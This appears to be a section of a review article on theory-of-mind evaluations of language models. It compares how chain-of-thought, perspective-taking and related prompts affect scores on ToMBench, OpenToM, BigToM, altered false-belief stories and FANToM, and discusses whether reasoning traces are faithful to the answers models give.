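For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 new multiple-choice questions about emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and indirect speech. They tested ten models from 2023 with plain and step-by-step prompts, and concluded that chain-of-thought prompting "almost never improves" performance. The overall averages support this, rising only from 54.4% to 54.6% with step-by-step prompts on the English questions and from 55.3% to 55.7% on the Chinese ones. On belief questions the average fell slightly, from 58.0% to 56.8% in English.

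The one clear exception in their results is questions about knowledge, which concern what a character can know from what they have seen or been told. The average score on these questions rose from 34.0% to 40.8% in English and from 34.4% to 40.7% in Chinese. Nine of the ten models improved on the English version. The strongest, a GPT-4 model from November 2023, rose from 52.1% to 60.4% on knowledge but lost almost seven points on intentions, so gains and losses on different types of question can cancel out in the overall average.

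The type of question mattered even more in *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which uses longer stories where one character moves an object and another may or may not notice. In one, Amy moves a rubber duck from a bucket to her backpack, and Sam secretly sees her do it. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, on first-order questions. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise a model for always choosing the most common answer.

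| Question | Plain prompt | Step by step | Perspective-taking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Sam think the duck is still where it started? | 0.643 | 0.942 | 0.838 |
| Where exactly does Sam think it is? | 0.507 | 0.450 | 0.485 |
| Does Sam think it has become easier or harder to get at? | 0.658 | 0.835 | 0.720 |
| How does Sam feel about what Amy did? | 0.544 | 0.580 | 0.488 |

Chain-of-thought prompting brought GPT-4-Turbo close to the human score of 0.990 on whether Sam thinks the duck has moved. The gain was even larger on the second-order version, from 0.442 to 0.828. But its scores for naming the duck's exact location fell on both first-order and second-order questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model Mixtral showed the same pattern. This is odd, because a model that correctly infers that Sam saw the move should be able to name the backpack. Part of the problem may be that the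 exact-location question requires a precise answer, which is a different skill from tracking the belief. A researcher who had asked only one of these location questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Similar differences appear outside theory of mind. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step prompts and 56.1 without. In the paper's own experiments with 14 models, these prompts again produced little or no gain on commonsense questions, including a set about everyday social situations.

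A belief story belongs to both categories because it requires common sense about who can see what and also requires tracking changes, which Sprague and colleagues count as symbolic reasoning. They also found that written steps help mainly with carrying out a plan and less with choosing one. If that holds for belief stories, written steps should help a model that already separates Sally's belief from the marble's real location, but do little for one that tracks only the marble's location.

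### The same sentence in a different place

*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) tests a one-sentence alternative to SimToM. The researchers began the model's reply with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", substituting the relevant character's name, and let the model continue from there without filtering the story. This technique is called prefilling, or prefixing. They compared it with a plain prompt and with the opening "Let's think step-by-step" on English questions from ToMBench and on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. Both tests have four answer options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows average first-order scores for three open models from 2024.

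| Model and test | Plain prompt | "Step-by-step" opening | "Shoes" opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The "shoes" opening always scored highest on these averages, but for the two models other than Llama-3-8B it beat the plain prompt by only about two or three points. On ToMBench's belief questions alone, Llama-3-70B scored 73.6% with the plain prompt, 80.5% with the "shoes" opening, and 71.1% with the "step-by-step" opening. On second-order false beliefs in ToMATO, Llama-3-8B scored roughly 51% with either opening, compared with 32.8% with the plain prompt.

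The placement of the step-by-step sentence made a bigger difference than its wording. Llama-3-8B scored 25.6% on ToMATO, no better than guessing, when the sentence came at the end of the prompt, and 64.0% when the same sentence came at the start of the reply. Putting it in the prompt probably disrupted how the model answered, not its ability to track beliefs. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, likewise fell from 77.7% to 50.5% on ToMATO when the prompt included the step-by-step sentence. Some of the losses that other researchers attribute to step-by-step reasoning may also come from disrupted answering.

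The prompt had to include the character's name. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-8B's ToMATO score dropped from 62.8% to 29.4% with "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", which names no one. Length did not explain the gains, since tasks on which the new opening produced longer reasoning did not reliably improve more. But Shinoda and colleagues deliberately chose tests in which nothing in the world changes during the story. Their results therefore concern working out what someone thinks or feels, and are little evidence of how well models keep a belief up to date while objects move.

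### Steps, examples or hidden events

The best evidence on which component matters comes from prompt variations that Wilf and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions the model answered correctly.

| Prompt | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.25 | 41.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.0 | 56.25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a second prompt for the answer | 31.75 | 37.25 |
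| Perspective-taking and answer in one prompt | 58.75 | 50.75 |
| Perspective-taking, then a second prompt for the answer | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| The same, with three worked examples of perspective-taking | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| People choose the events, and the model answers | 96 | 96 |

Splitting ordinary reasoning over two prompts gave the lowest scores in the table, so SimToM's advantage doesn't come merely from having two stages. When the model took the character's perspective and answered in the same prompt, with the full story still in view, it lost about 20 points on both tests and often answered with the true state of the world. Worked examples of filtering the story added 4.5 points on ToMi and 20 on BigToM. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that its main difficulty was deciding what the character knew.

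That difficulty may matter most when a model has to predict what someone will do. *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models* (Lin, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigToM and reported belief and action questions separately. When a character had a false belief, the model named that belief correctly 94.5% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 95.5% with SimToM. It predicted the resulting action correctly only 35.5% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 58.0% with SimToM. Accuracy on the action questions rose to 77.0% when the model first worked out what the character perceived, believed and wanted, in that order, with the full story still in the prompt. The researchers did not test a plain prompt, so these figures can't show whether step-by-step reasoning improves on answering directly.

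Researchers can also get a model to account for what a character doesn't know without hiding events from it. Jeon and Lee first tested this by inserting a phrase into the stories before each event a character had missed, saying that the character did not know about it. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially, and accuracy on true-belief questions did not fall. They then built a prompt, PICTURE, that leaves the story intact, asks the model what the character does and doesn't know, and tells it to think step by step. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 83.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions and 86.0% on BigToM's, compared with 81.0% and 70.4% with SimToM in the same experiments.

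Deletion can also cause errors, because a model that filters out an event the character did see can't recover it. *UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues, 2025) found that SimToM lowered scores on ToMBench's false-belief task for all five models tested. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 89.5% to 79.5%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 42.3% to 15.7%. The researchers suggest that simulating a character leads models to invent beliefs or overthink simple questions, but they did not test this. SimToM helped GPT-4o on other tasks, such as recognising hints, where its score rose from 76.7% to 83.5%.

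Solved examples can help even when they contain no reasoning. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, showed models up to four questions with their answers before each *OpenToM* question. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 42.5% to 56.4% and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 40.5% to 60.4%, but GPT-oss-20B's fell from 35.6% to 28.9%. The examples came from the same group of stories as the test question, so they may have revealed facts as well as shown what a good answer looks like.

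Adding reasoning steps is the least reliable of the three ingredients and can raise or lower scores by 30 points or more, depending on the model and the question. Worked examples usually help, partly by showing the model how to settle on an answer. The most consistent gains on the Sally-Anne-style stories come from making the model establish what the character missed before it answers. Prompts can do this by hiding those events or by stating outright that the character doesn't know about them.

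### Do these prompts still matter?

Stronger models make fewer errors for a prompt to correct. On BigToM's false-belief questions, Jeon and Lee found that GPT-4o scored 88.6% with a plain prompt, 90.2% with step-by-step reasoning, 91.5% with SimToM and 96.5% with PICTURE. The plain step-by-step instruction raised GPT-4o's score by less than two points, compared with 15 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same questions. PICTURE still eliminated more than two thirds of the errors GPT-4o made with the plain prompt.

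In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues ran a broader comparison on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B from 2025. They tried step-by-step reasoning, SimToM, reminders of a character's mental state, and prompts that keep an explicit record of beliefs. The plain step-by-step instruction was the best of these prompts in only two of the twelve combinations of three models and four tests. On *OpenToM*, the best prompt added about six points for Llama, five for Qwen and 0.2 for GPT-oss-20B.

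The flat result for GPT-oss-20B may be weak evidence about whether prompts help newer models. On another of the tests, which has seven or eight answer options, it scored 13.0% with a plain prompt, which is what guessing would give. A model from 2025 that performs at that level may not have been answering in the way it was trained to.

The reminders worked best on SimpleToM, a test with separate questions about what a character knows and what they will do. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised its behaviour accuracy to 63.2% by helping it use what it had already recognised.

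For reasoning models, which write out steps unprompted, more thinking is not always better. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), step-by-step prompts still improved the scores of models without such training, while reasoning models did better when the researchers limited the length of their reasoning. (Why longer reasoning can hurt is a matter for "Longer reasoning: models trained to think before answering".)

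## Altered stories and checks on the reasoning itself

In many of the stories used in the prompt comparisons, a character misses a change and keeps an outdated belief. A model that has learned this plot can answer correctly without tracking beliefs. Researchers test for this shortcut by altering a story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

### The transparent bag

The best-known dispute over such alterations began in early 2023. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models 40 false-belief tasks. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of them, which he compared to the performance of six-year-olds, and the newer GPT-3.5 did better. One task used the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" from the first section. Sam reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability when continuing the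 sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead her, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. When the sentence to complete was about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on this sentence too. Ullman traced the discrepancy to an extra space in the prompt, which was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely word. This supports his view that the model's answers were fragile, but it also shows that one probability from one wording is weak evidence.

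Ullman made a total of eight alterations to two of the 40 tasks. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label when she could not read (98%) and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In a story where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, it gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was still in the basket.

Ullman argues that the eight failures should count for more than Kosinski's successes, even though there are fewer of them. If a machine solves a hundred easy multiplication problems and then fails on 213 × 261, we conclude that it never learned to multiply, rather than that it has learned 99% of it.

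The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter standard, counting a task as solved only if a model got eight scenarios right: the false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks by this standard, and GPT-4 solved 75%, the figure given in the first section. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, still wanted further controls to rule out associative learning.

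GPT-4 also had trouble with transparent containers. To find out why, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added a few words at a time to 14 stories like Sam's and ran each version 20 times. The model chose between the real contents and those named on the label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Wording in the story | GPT-4 correct |
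|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Accuracy reached 90% only when the story said that the character recognized the contents, so Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer recognition from looking. Keller and Eisenmann take this as a gap in the model's knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. The two are hard to separate here, because working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of belief tracking, and the model can skip that step when the story says the character recognizes the popcorn.

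Neither experiment tested written reasoning. Ullman recorded the probability of the next words, and Pi and colleagues limited replies to 30 tokens. A model allowed to reason in writing might make the missing inference that she knows the bag holds popcorn because it is transparent and she is looking at it.

### Ten alterations, with and without steps

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven base stories, four about mislabelled containers and three about objects that move or change in someone's absence, and altered each one in up to ten ways, which gave 68 stories. Each story has 16 questions, for a total of 1,088. Some are about a false belief, and others are controls about the real situation or about a character who knows the truth.

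The six models were open ones from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-70B, Vicuna-33B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B, Llama-3-70B and DBRX. The researchers left out reasoning models because they could not control the layout of those models' traces. (How reasoning models handle altered stories is a matter for "Longer reasoning: models trained to think before answering".)

Each model answered with and without written steps, after seeing one worked example of the format. When using steps, the model had to write down the character's belief after every sentence of the story before answering. This is more demanding than "Let's think step by step" and amounts to filling in Sally's column of the Sally-Anne table one row at a time.

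The table shows the average accuracy of the six models on the false-belief questions and their altered counterparts.

| Story | Direct answer | With steps | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% | +22 |
| A known liar tells the character something | 36.1% | 61.1% | +25 |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% | +12 |
| The question is about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% | +6 |
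| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% | +5 |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% | +4 |
| The character relies on what has always been true before | 50.8% | 51.9% | +1 |
| The character can't read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% | −8 |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% | −9 |
| The object changes by itself, as when fruit ripens | 55.7% | 43.6% | −12 |
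| The character must infer the contents from someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% | −12 |
| All of the above | 49.9% | 53.8% | +4 |

The last row includes the unaltered stories, so it overstates how much the steps helped on altered ones. The plain average of the ten alterations rose only from 47.2% to 48.3%. Written steps widened the gap between unaltered and altered stories from 20 points to 41. If Nickel and colleagues had tested only the standard stories, they would have found a large and fairly general benefit.

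Step-by-step reasoning did not help with the control questions either. Average accuracy across all the questions rose from about 78.5% to 79.1%. The researchers saw losses on questions about what was actually true, which is unsurprising when the model has just listed what somebody believes.

They suggest that step-by-step reasoning does harm when the answer depends on a detail from early in the story, such as a character being unable to read, because the model then gives too much weight to what comes later. This explanation fits some of the losses, but the largest gain came on stories about liars, where the model must also apply earlier background, in this case a character's reputation for lying. The researchers did not test the explanation.

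The individual figures are also very uncertain. The table uses only two questions per story, so a model's score on one alteration rests on 6 to 14 answers. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on the stories about feelings fell by 28.6 points, which is four questions out of 14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 60 points to a gain of 2. The direction of change is more consistent for a few alterations. All six models improved on the stories about liars, and none improved on the stories about objects that change by themselves. But all six models were tested on the same few stories, so even this agreement may not carry over to new ones.

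### How to score a trace sentence by sentence

Because the models wrote a belief after each sentence, Nickel and colleagues could check the reasoning as well as the answer. They went through every story by hand and listed the beliefs that the character could reasonably hold at each point. Where a sentence was ambiguous, they accepted more than one. The following story is one of those in which the character has to use someone's feelings as evidence:

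| What the story says | What Esther believes is in the box |
|---|---|
| 1. Esther finds an opaque gift box with a card | Unknown |
| 2. She doesn't know what is inside | Unknown |
| 3. She shakes it and hears small pieces, perhaps truffles or licorice | Unknown |
| 4. She reads the card | Unknown |
| 5. It is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present | Unknown |
| 6. She once told them that she likes truffles and no other sweets, not even licorice | Truffles |
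| 7. The box contains licorice and no truffles | Truffles |
| 8. She doesn't open it | Truffles |

A program then compares the model's list with the valid one, in order. A trace may leave out repetitions, but every belief in it has to be valid at that point, it can't skip a change, and its last entry has to match the last valid belief. Some invented traces show how this works:

- "Unknown, truffles" passes, because it omits only repetitions.
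- "Unknown, truffles, licorice" fails. The model has followed Esther correctly up to the sixth sentence and then replaced her belief with the real contents.
- "Unknown, licorice, truffles" also fails, although it ends correctly. Nothing in the story gives Esther a reason to settle on licorice.

The score is all or nothing, so a trace with one bad entry counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Softer measures, based on how much of the model's list overlaps with the valid one, mostly showed weaker links with the final answers.

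### Correct traces and correct answers

If a model uses its trace, its answers should be right more often when the trace is right. Nickel and colleagues measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. Let *a* be the number of questions where the trace and answer are both correct, *d* the number where both are wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers where only one of them is correct. Then

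φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

φ is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If both are correct on 40 out of 100 questions, both are wrong on 40, and each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs on 10, φ is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6. If both are correct on 33, both are wrong on 33, and each kind of mismatch occurs on 17, φ is 0.32.

The six models fell almost exactly in this range, from 0.31 for Yi-34B to 0.58 for Llama-3-70B. Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly faithful, meaning that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. By their own threshold of 0.4, though, Yi-34B and Vicuna-33B (0.34) fall short on this measure. The mismatches matter too, since a model that writes the right belief and then gives a different answer has contradicted itself. (That problem belongs to "Self-contradiction: what is measured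 and what changes".)

They also compared how much step-by-step prompting helped when the trace was correct and when it was incorrect. In five models, accuracy rose substantially only with correct traces, but Mixtral's accuracy rose more with incorrect traces than with correct ones. The researchers call this a placebo effect because the prompt helped in some way other than through the reasoning it produced, though they don't know how.

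These correlations are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The scoring rule requires a correct trace to end with the character's final belief, which is normally the answer to the question. A model that copied its last entry into the answer would show a high correlation, however it arrived at that entry. Differences in story difficulty could also produce a correlation, because a model that understands a story is likely to write a good trace and give a good answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the trace. Prakash and colleagues showed that Llama-3-70B can work out simple beliefs internally before it writes anything.

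### Does the trace cause the answer?

To find out whether a trace affects the answer, researchers have to change the trace and see what happens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a model of 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
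- They reworded the beginning and let the model write the rest.
- They replaced all of the reasoning with rows of dots.

Results varied widely across eight multiple-choice tests, none of which involved belief tracking. On algebra problems, answers given with and without reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. The dots brought no improvement, so extra processing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. A similar test could help explain Mixtral's placebo effect.

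Answers could also depend heavily on the written reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other test except algebra. So the tiny average gain on altered stories doesn't mean that models ignored their written reasoning. They may have used it but reached wrong answers as often as right ones.

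*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) refines the dots test by replacing the whole trace with a single set of three dots and counting the trace as faithful if the answer changes. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may be able to reach it with or without the trace. Llama-3-70B answered all 14 of Nickel and colleagues' unaltered false-belief questions correctly with and without steps, so deleting its traces there would probably not change its answers.

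Researchers sometimes corrupt part of a worked solution and give it back to a model to see whether its answer changes. Even if it does, the model may not have been relying on the corrupted reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) examined this method using school-level maths problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, by 76 points. When he first removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption cut accuracy by only 4 points. The model had relied mostly on the answer line rather than the late reasoning steps.

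Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The effect depends heavily on the model. In a similar arithmetic test with correct steps and a wrong last line, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 never gave the right answer, while the 32-billion-parameter version gave it 94% of the time. The models Nickel and colleagues tested have between 33 and 132 billion parameters, so they may be less prone to the effect, although most come from other model families and were tested on belief stories instead of arithmetic.

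The earlier steps can still be useful even when a model follows the last line. Garcia found that models had settled on their final answer early in the reasoning less than 5% of the time, which suggests the steps helped produce the line the model later copied. He recommends three checks for any corruption experiment: whether the model can answer without the reasoning, where the reasoning states the answer, and what happens when researchers corrupt each part of the reasoning in turn.

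All three apply to Esther's gift box. Changing the final "truffles" to "licorice" would mainly test whether the model copies its last entry. A more informative experiment would change an earlier entry, for instance by writing "licorice" after the third sentence, and let the model complete the trace. If the error carried through to the end, the model would be basing each entry on the one before. If the model returned to "truffles" at the sixth sentence, it would be working from the story again. Nickel and colleagues did not intervene on the traces in this way, so their correlations can't distinguish a model that uses its list of beliefs to reach an answer from one that writes the list alongside an answer it would have given anyway.

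## Conversations among several people

In the story of Esther's gift box, the narrator spells out what Esther sees, hears and reads, but a conversation has no narrator. If someone joins halfway through, a reader has to notice when they arrived and remember what the others had already said. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built *FANToM*, the test that appears in several comparisons above, from such conversations. They wanted to avoid a weakness of written stories, which often reveal the answer with sentences like "Carlos did not see this".

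Two experiments, one from 2023 and one from 2025, can isolate the effect of written reasoning because they ran the same models on FANToM with and without it. The newer studies in this section did not make that comparison and mainly show what remains hard for models.

### Six questions about one dog

In the main example, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey comes back. The researchers turn a factual question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", into six types of question about who has the answer.

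| Type | Question | Form of answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free text | She doesn't know |
| Belief | The same | Choice of two | She doesn't know (not "a golden retriever") |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | List | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability | Does David know it? (and so on for each person) | Yes or no | Yes |
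| Information access | The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | List | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access | Does Sally know this? (and so on for each person) | Yes or no | Yes |

All six questions depend on who heard the breed. The answerability questions add a step, because the model has to find the breed itself. The wrong answers to the belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do. Kim (2023) points out in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* that a model that simply copies the most relevant piece of information will therefore score badly.

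FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. OpenAI's davinci-003 model wrote the conversations from templates. Two or three people start chatting about a topic such as pets, and others come and go, with up to five present at once. Anyone who leaves gives one of 64 stock reasons, such as an expiring parking meter. GPT-4 then wrote the factual questions and answers. Paid workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 8.6% of the question sets.

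The model reads either a short or a full version of each conversation. The short version contains only the part where one person leaves and someone joins or returns. It averages about 14 turns, and the full version averages about 25. At 22 words per turn, that is roughly 300 and 540 words, compared with about 23 words for a ToMi story.

The strictest measure is the all-questions score, the share of question sets in which a model correctly answers every question about the same piece of information. The main version leaves out the free-text questions. Each context has about 13 questions on average, but someone who has noticed that Kailey was out of the room should get all of them right. The people who took the test came close to this, scoring between 90.6% and 93.8% on the separate types of question and 87.5% on all of them together.

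### The effect of written steps

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested models with a plain prompt and with "let's think step by step". The table gives the all-questions scores, in percent, for four of these models.

| Model | Short, plain | Short, with steps | Full, plain | Full, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June) | 12.3 | 26.6 | 4.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4 (October) | 4.1 | 14.8 | 1.4 | – |
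| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| davinci-003 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

This report omits the figure for October's GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning on full conversations. The published row is identical in every column to the row without such reasoning, which looks like a copying error.

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled GPT-4's June score and more than tripled its October score, but the best result is still 61 points below the human score. The two GPT-4 rows have the same version number. Since nominally the same model can lose 12 points between June and October, small differences between models on this test don't mean much.

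Most of the June gain came from the list questions. On short conversations, GPT-4's accuracy at listing everyone who had access to a piece of information rose from 36.4% to 63.6%, while its accuracy on the two-choice belief questions rose from 73.3% to 80.6%. Its score for answering yes or no about each person rose only from 90.3 to 92.1. This may be because writing out steps makes the model go through the participants one at a time, which the yes-or-no questions already force it to do.

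The longer version was harder with or without step-by-step reasoning. When the June version of GPT-4 had to find the relevant passage in the full conversation, its score fell by nearly two thirds if it answered directly and by about two fifths if it reasoned step by step. This fits the theory that irrelevant events add to the difficulty, and suggests that reasoning reduces this added difficulty without removing it.

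Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with models from 2024 on 64 short conversations. GPT-4o's all-questions score rose from 11.1% to 40.7% with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 1.9% to 17.0%, Llama 3.3 70B from 0% to 11.3%, and Qwen 2.5 72B from 0% to 1.9%. The percentages imply only about 53 question sets, so Qwen's improvement is a single set. GPT-4o's is about 16 sets, which is hard to put down to chance. (The reasoning models in this study belong to "Longer reasoning: models trained to think before answering".)

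The benefit is therefore much clearer here than on most of the short stories. All the models named so far improved, although the weaker ones still scored close to zero.

### Fewer absent people, but also fewer present ones

A model can wrongly identify an absent person as knowing something, for instance by listing Kailey among those who know the breed, or wrongly leave out someone who was there, such as David.

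On the list questions in 2023, models credited absent people with knowledge more often than they left out people who had been present. Step-by-step reasoning made the first mistake less common, but most models then more often left out people who had been present. On the yes-or-no questions, reasoning again reduced the first mistake but had no consistent effect on the second. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps selectively, by making models better at identifying who does not know something.

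Most false-belief questions in other tests are about the person who missed something, so a general shift towards "she doesn't know" would raise the score even if the model became no better at telling who was in the room. In their 2025 study, Kim and colleagues also tested the four models on reworded ToMi stories and reported false-belief and true-belief questions separately, which makes it possible to check for such a shift.

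| Model | False belief, plain | False belief, with steps | True belief, plain | True belief, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 76.0 | 80.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5 | 70.5 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

All four models became more accurate on questions about false beliefs and less accurate on questions about true ones. The gains were larger than the losses, so average accuracy still rose by 3.5 to 10.5 points. Testing GPT-4o only on false beliefs would have shown an improvement of 37.5 points, although its average over both kinds of question rose by 7.5.

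The all-questions score guards against this, because a model that denies knowledge to everyone fails the questions about David and Sally. The improvement on FANToM is thus better evidence of belief tracking than a similar improvement on false-belief questions alone. It also helps explain why the score stayed low, since fixing one kind of mistake while making more of the other leaves many sets with at least one wrong answer. (Whether a model's answers about the same person agree with each other is a matter for "Self-contradiction: what is measured and what changes".)

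### Questions that bring in a third person

FANToM also has two forms of second-order questions. The first involves two people, as in "What does Linda think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" The second adds a third person, for example by replacing the first "Linda" with "David", so the model has one more participant to keep track of.

Kim and colleagues (2023) compare, for seven models, the gains from step-by-step reasoning on questions with and without a third person. Five of the seven gained more on the questions with a third person. Mistral 7B, for example, gained 13 points on these and 5 on the others. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning helps models track several people. If so, reasoning does not simply fail as more people are involved.

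The evidence is weak, though. The two exceptions were GPT-3.5-Turbo and the June version of GPT-4, which was the strongest of the seven models. That model gained 3 points on the questions without a third person and lost 1 on those with one. Falcon 40B had the largest gains, 33 and 38 points, but they may not be real. They come from free-text answers, which a program marks correct if they are closer in meaning to the right answer than to the wrong one. The researchers warn that nonsense can pass this check, so they also measure how many words an answer shares with the right one. When Falcon reasoned step by step, its score on that measure fell from 33.6 to 18.4, and its accuracy on the two-choice version of the belief questions fell slightly.

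The 2023 models generally did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, so nesting itself was not the main obstacle. The pattern persists in newer models. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used chain-of-thought prompting on 324 of FANToM's belief questions, and three of the four models they tested scored higher on the second-order ones. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, answered 90.2% of the second-order questions correctly and 77.4% of the first-order ones. Second-order questions may be easier to guess. In this test, as in the plain Sally-Anne story, a model can often get the right answer by ignoring the outer "what does David think".

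### Newer models and the human score

An informal 2026 rerun of FANToM tested much newer models on 174 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. GPT-5.5 got an all-questions score of 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The write-up compares these scores with 12.3%, the best 2023 score without written steps, but doesn't specify whether the new models' reasoning was switched on. If it was, the fair comparison is with 26.6%, the best 2023 score with written steps, and GPT-5.5's improvement is about 41 points instead of 55. The write-up gives no separate scores with reasoning switched off, so the rerun can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

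The grading changed too. The original researchers used programs that looked for set phrases and compared meanings, while the rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. The model is probably better at recognising correct answers in unusual wording, so some of the rise since 2023 could come from more accurate marking.

The gap to the human score of 87.5% is also less certain than it looks:

- Eleven computer science graduate students answered 32 question sets between them, with one person per set. So 87.5% is 28 sets out of 32, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%.
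- The students answered the two-choice belief questions and the two kinds of list, but not the yes-or-no questions. They had fewer chances to slip on each set than the models did.
- Kim and colleagues list the human score with the results for short conversations, while the rerun drew its sets from a range of lengths.

GPT-5.5's 67.4% is below that interval, so people probably still have an advantage, but it could be much smaller than 20 points. A fair comparison would give more people exactly the same questions.

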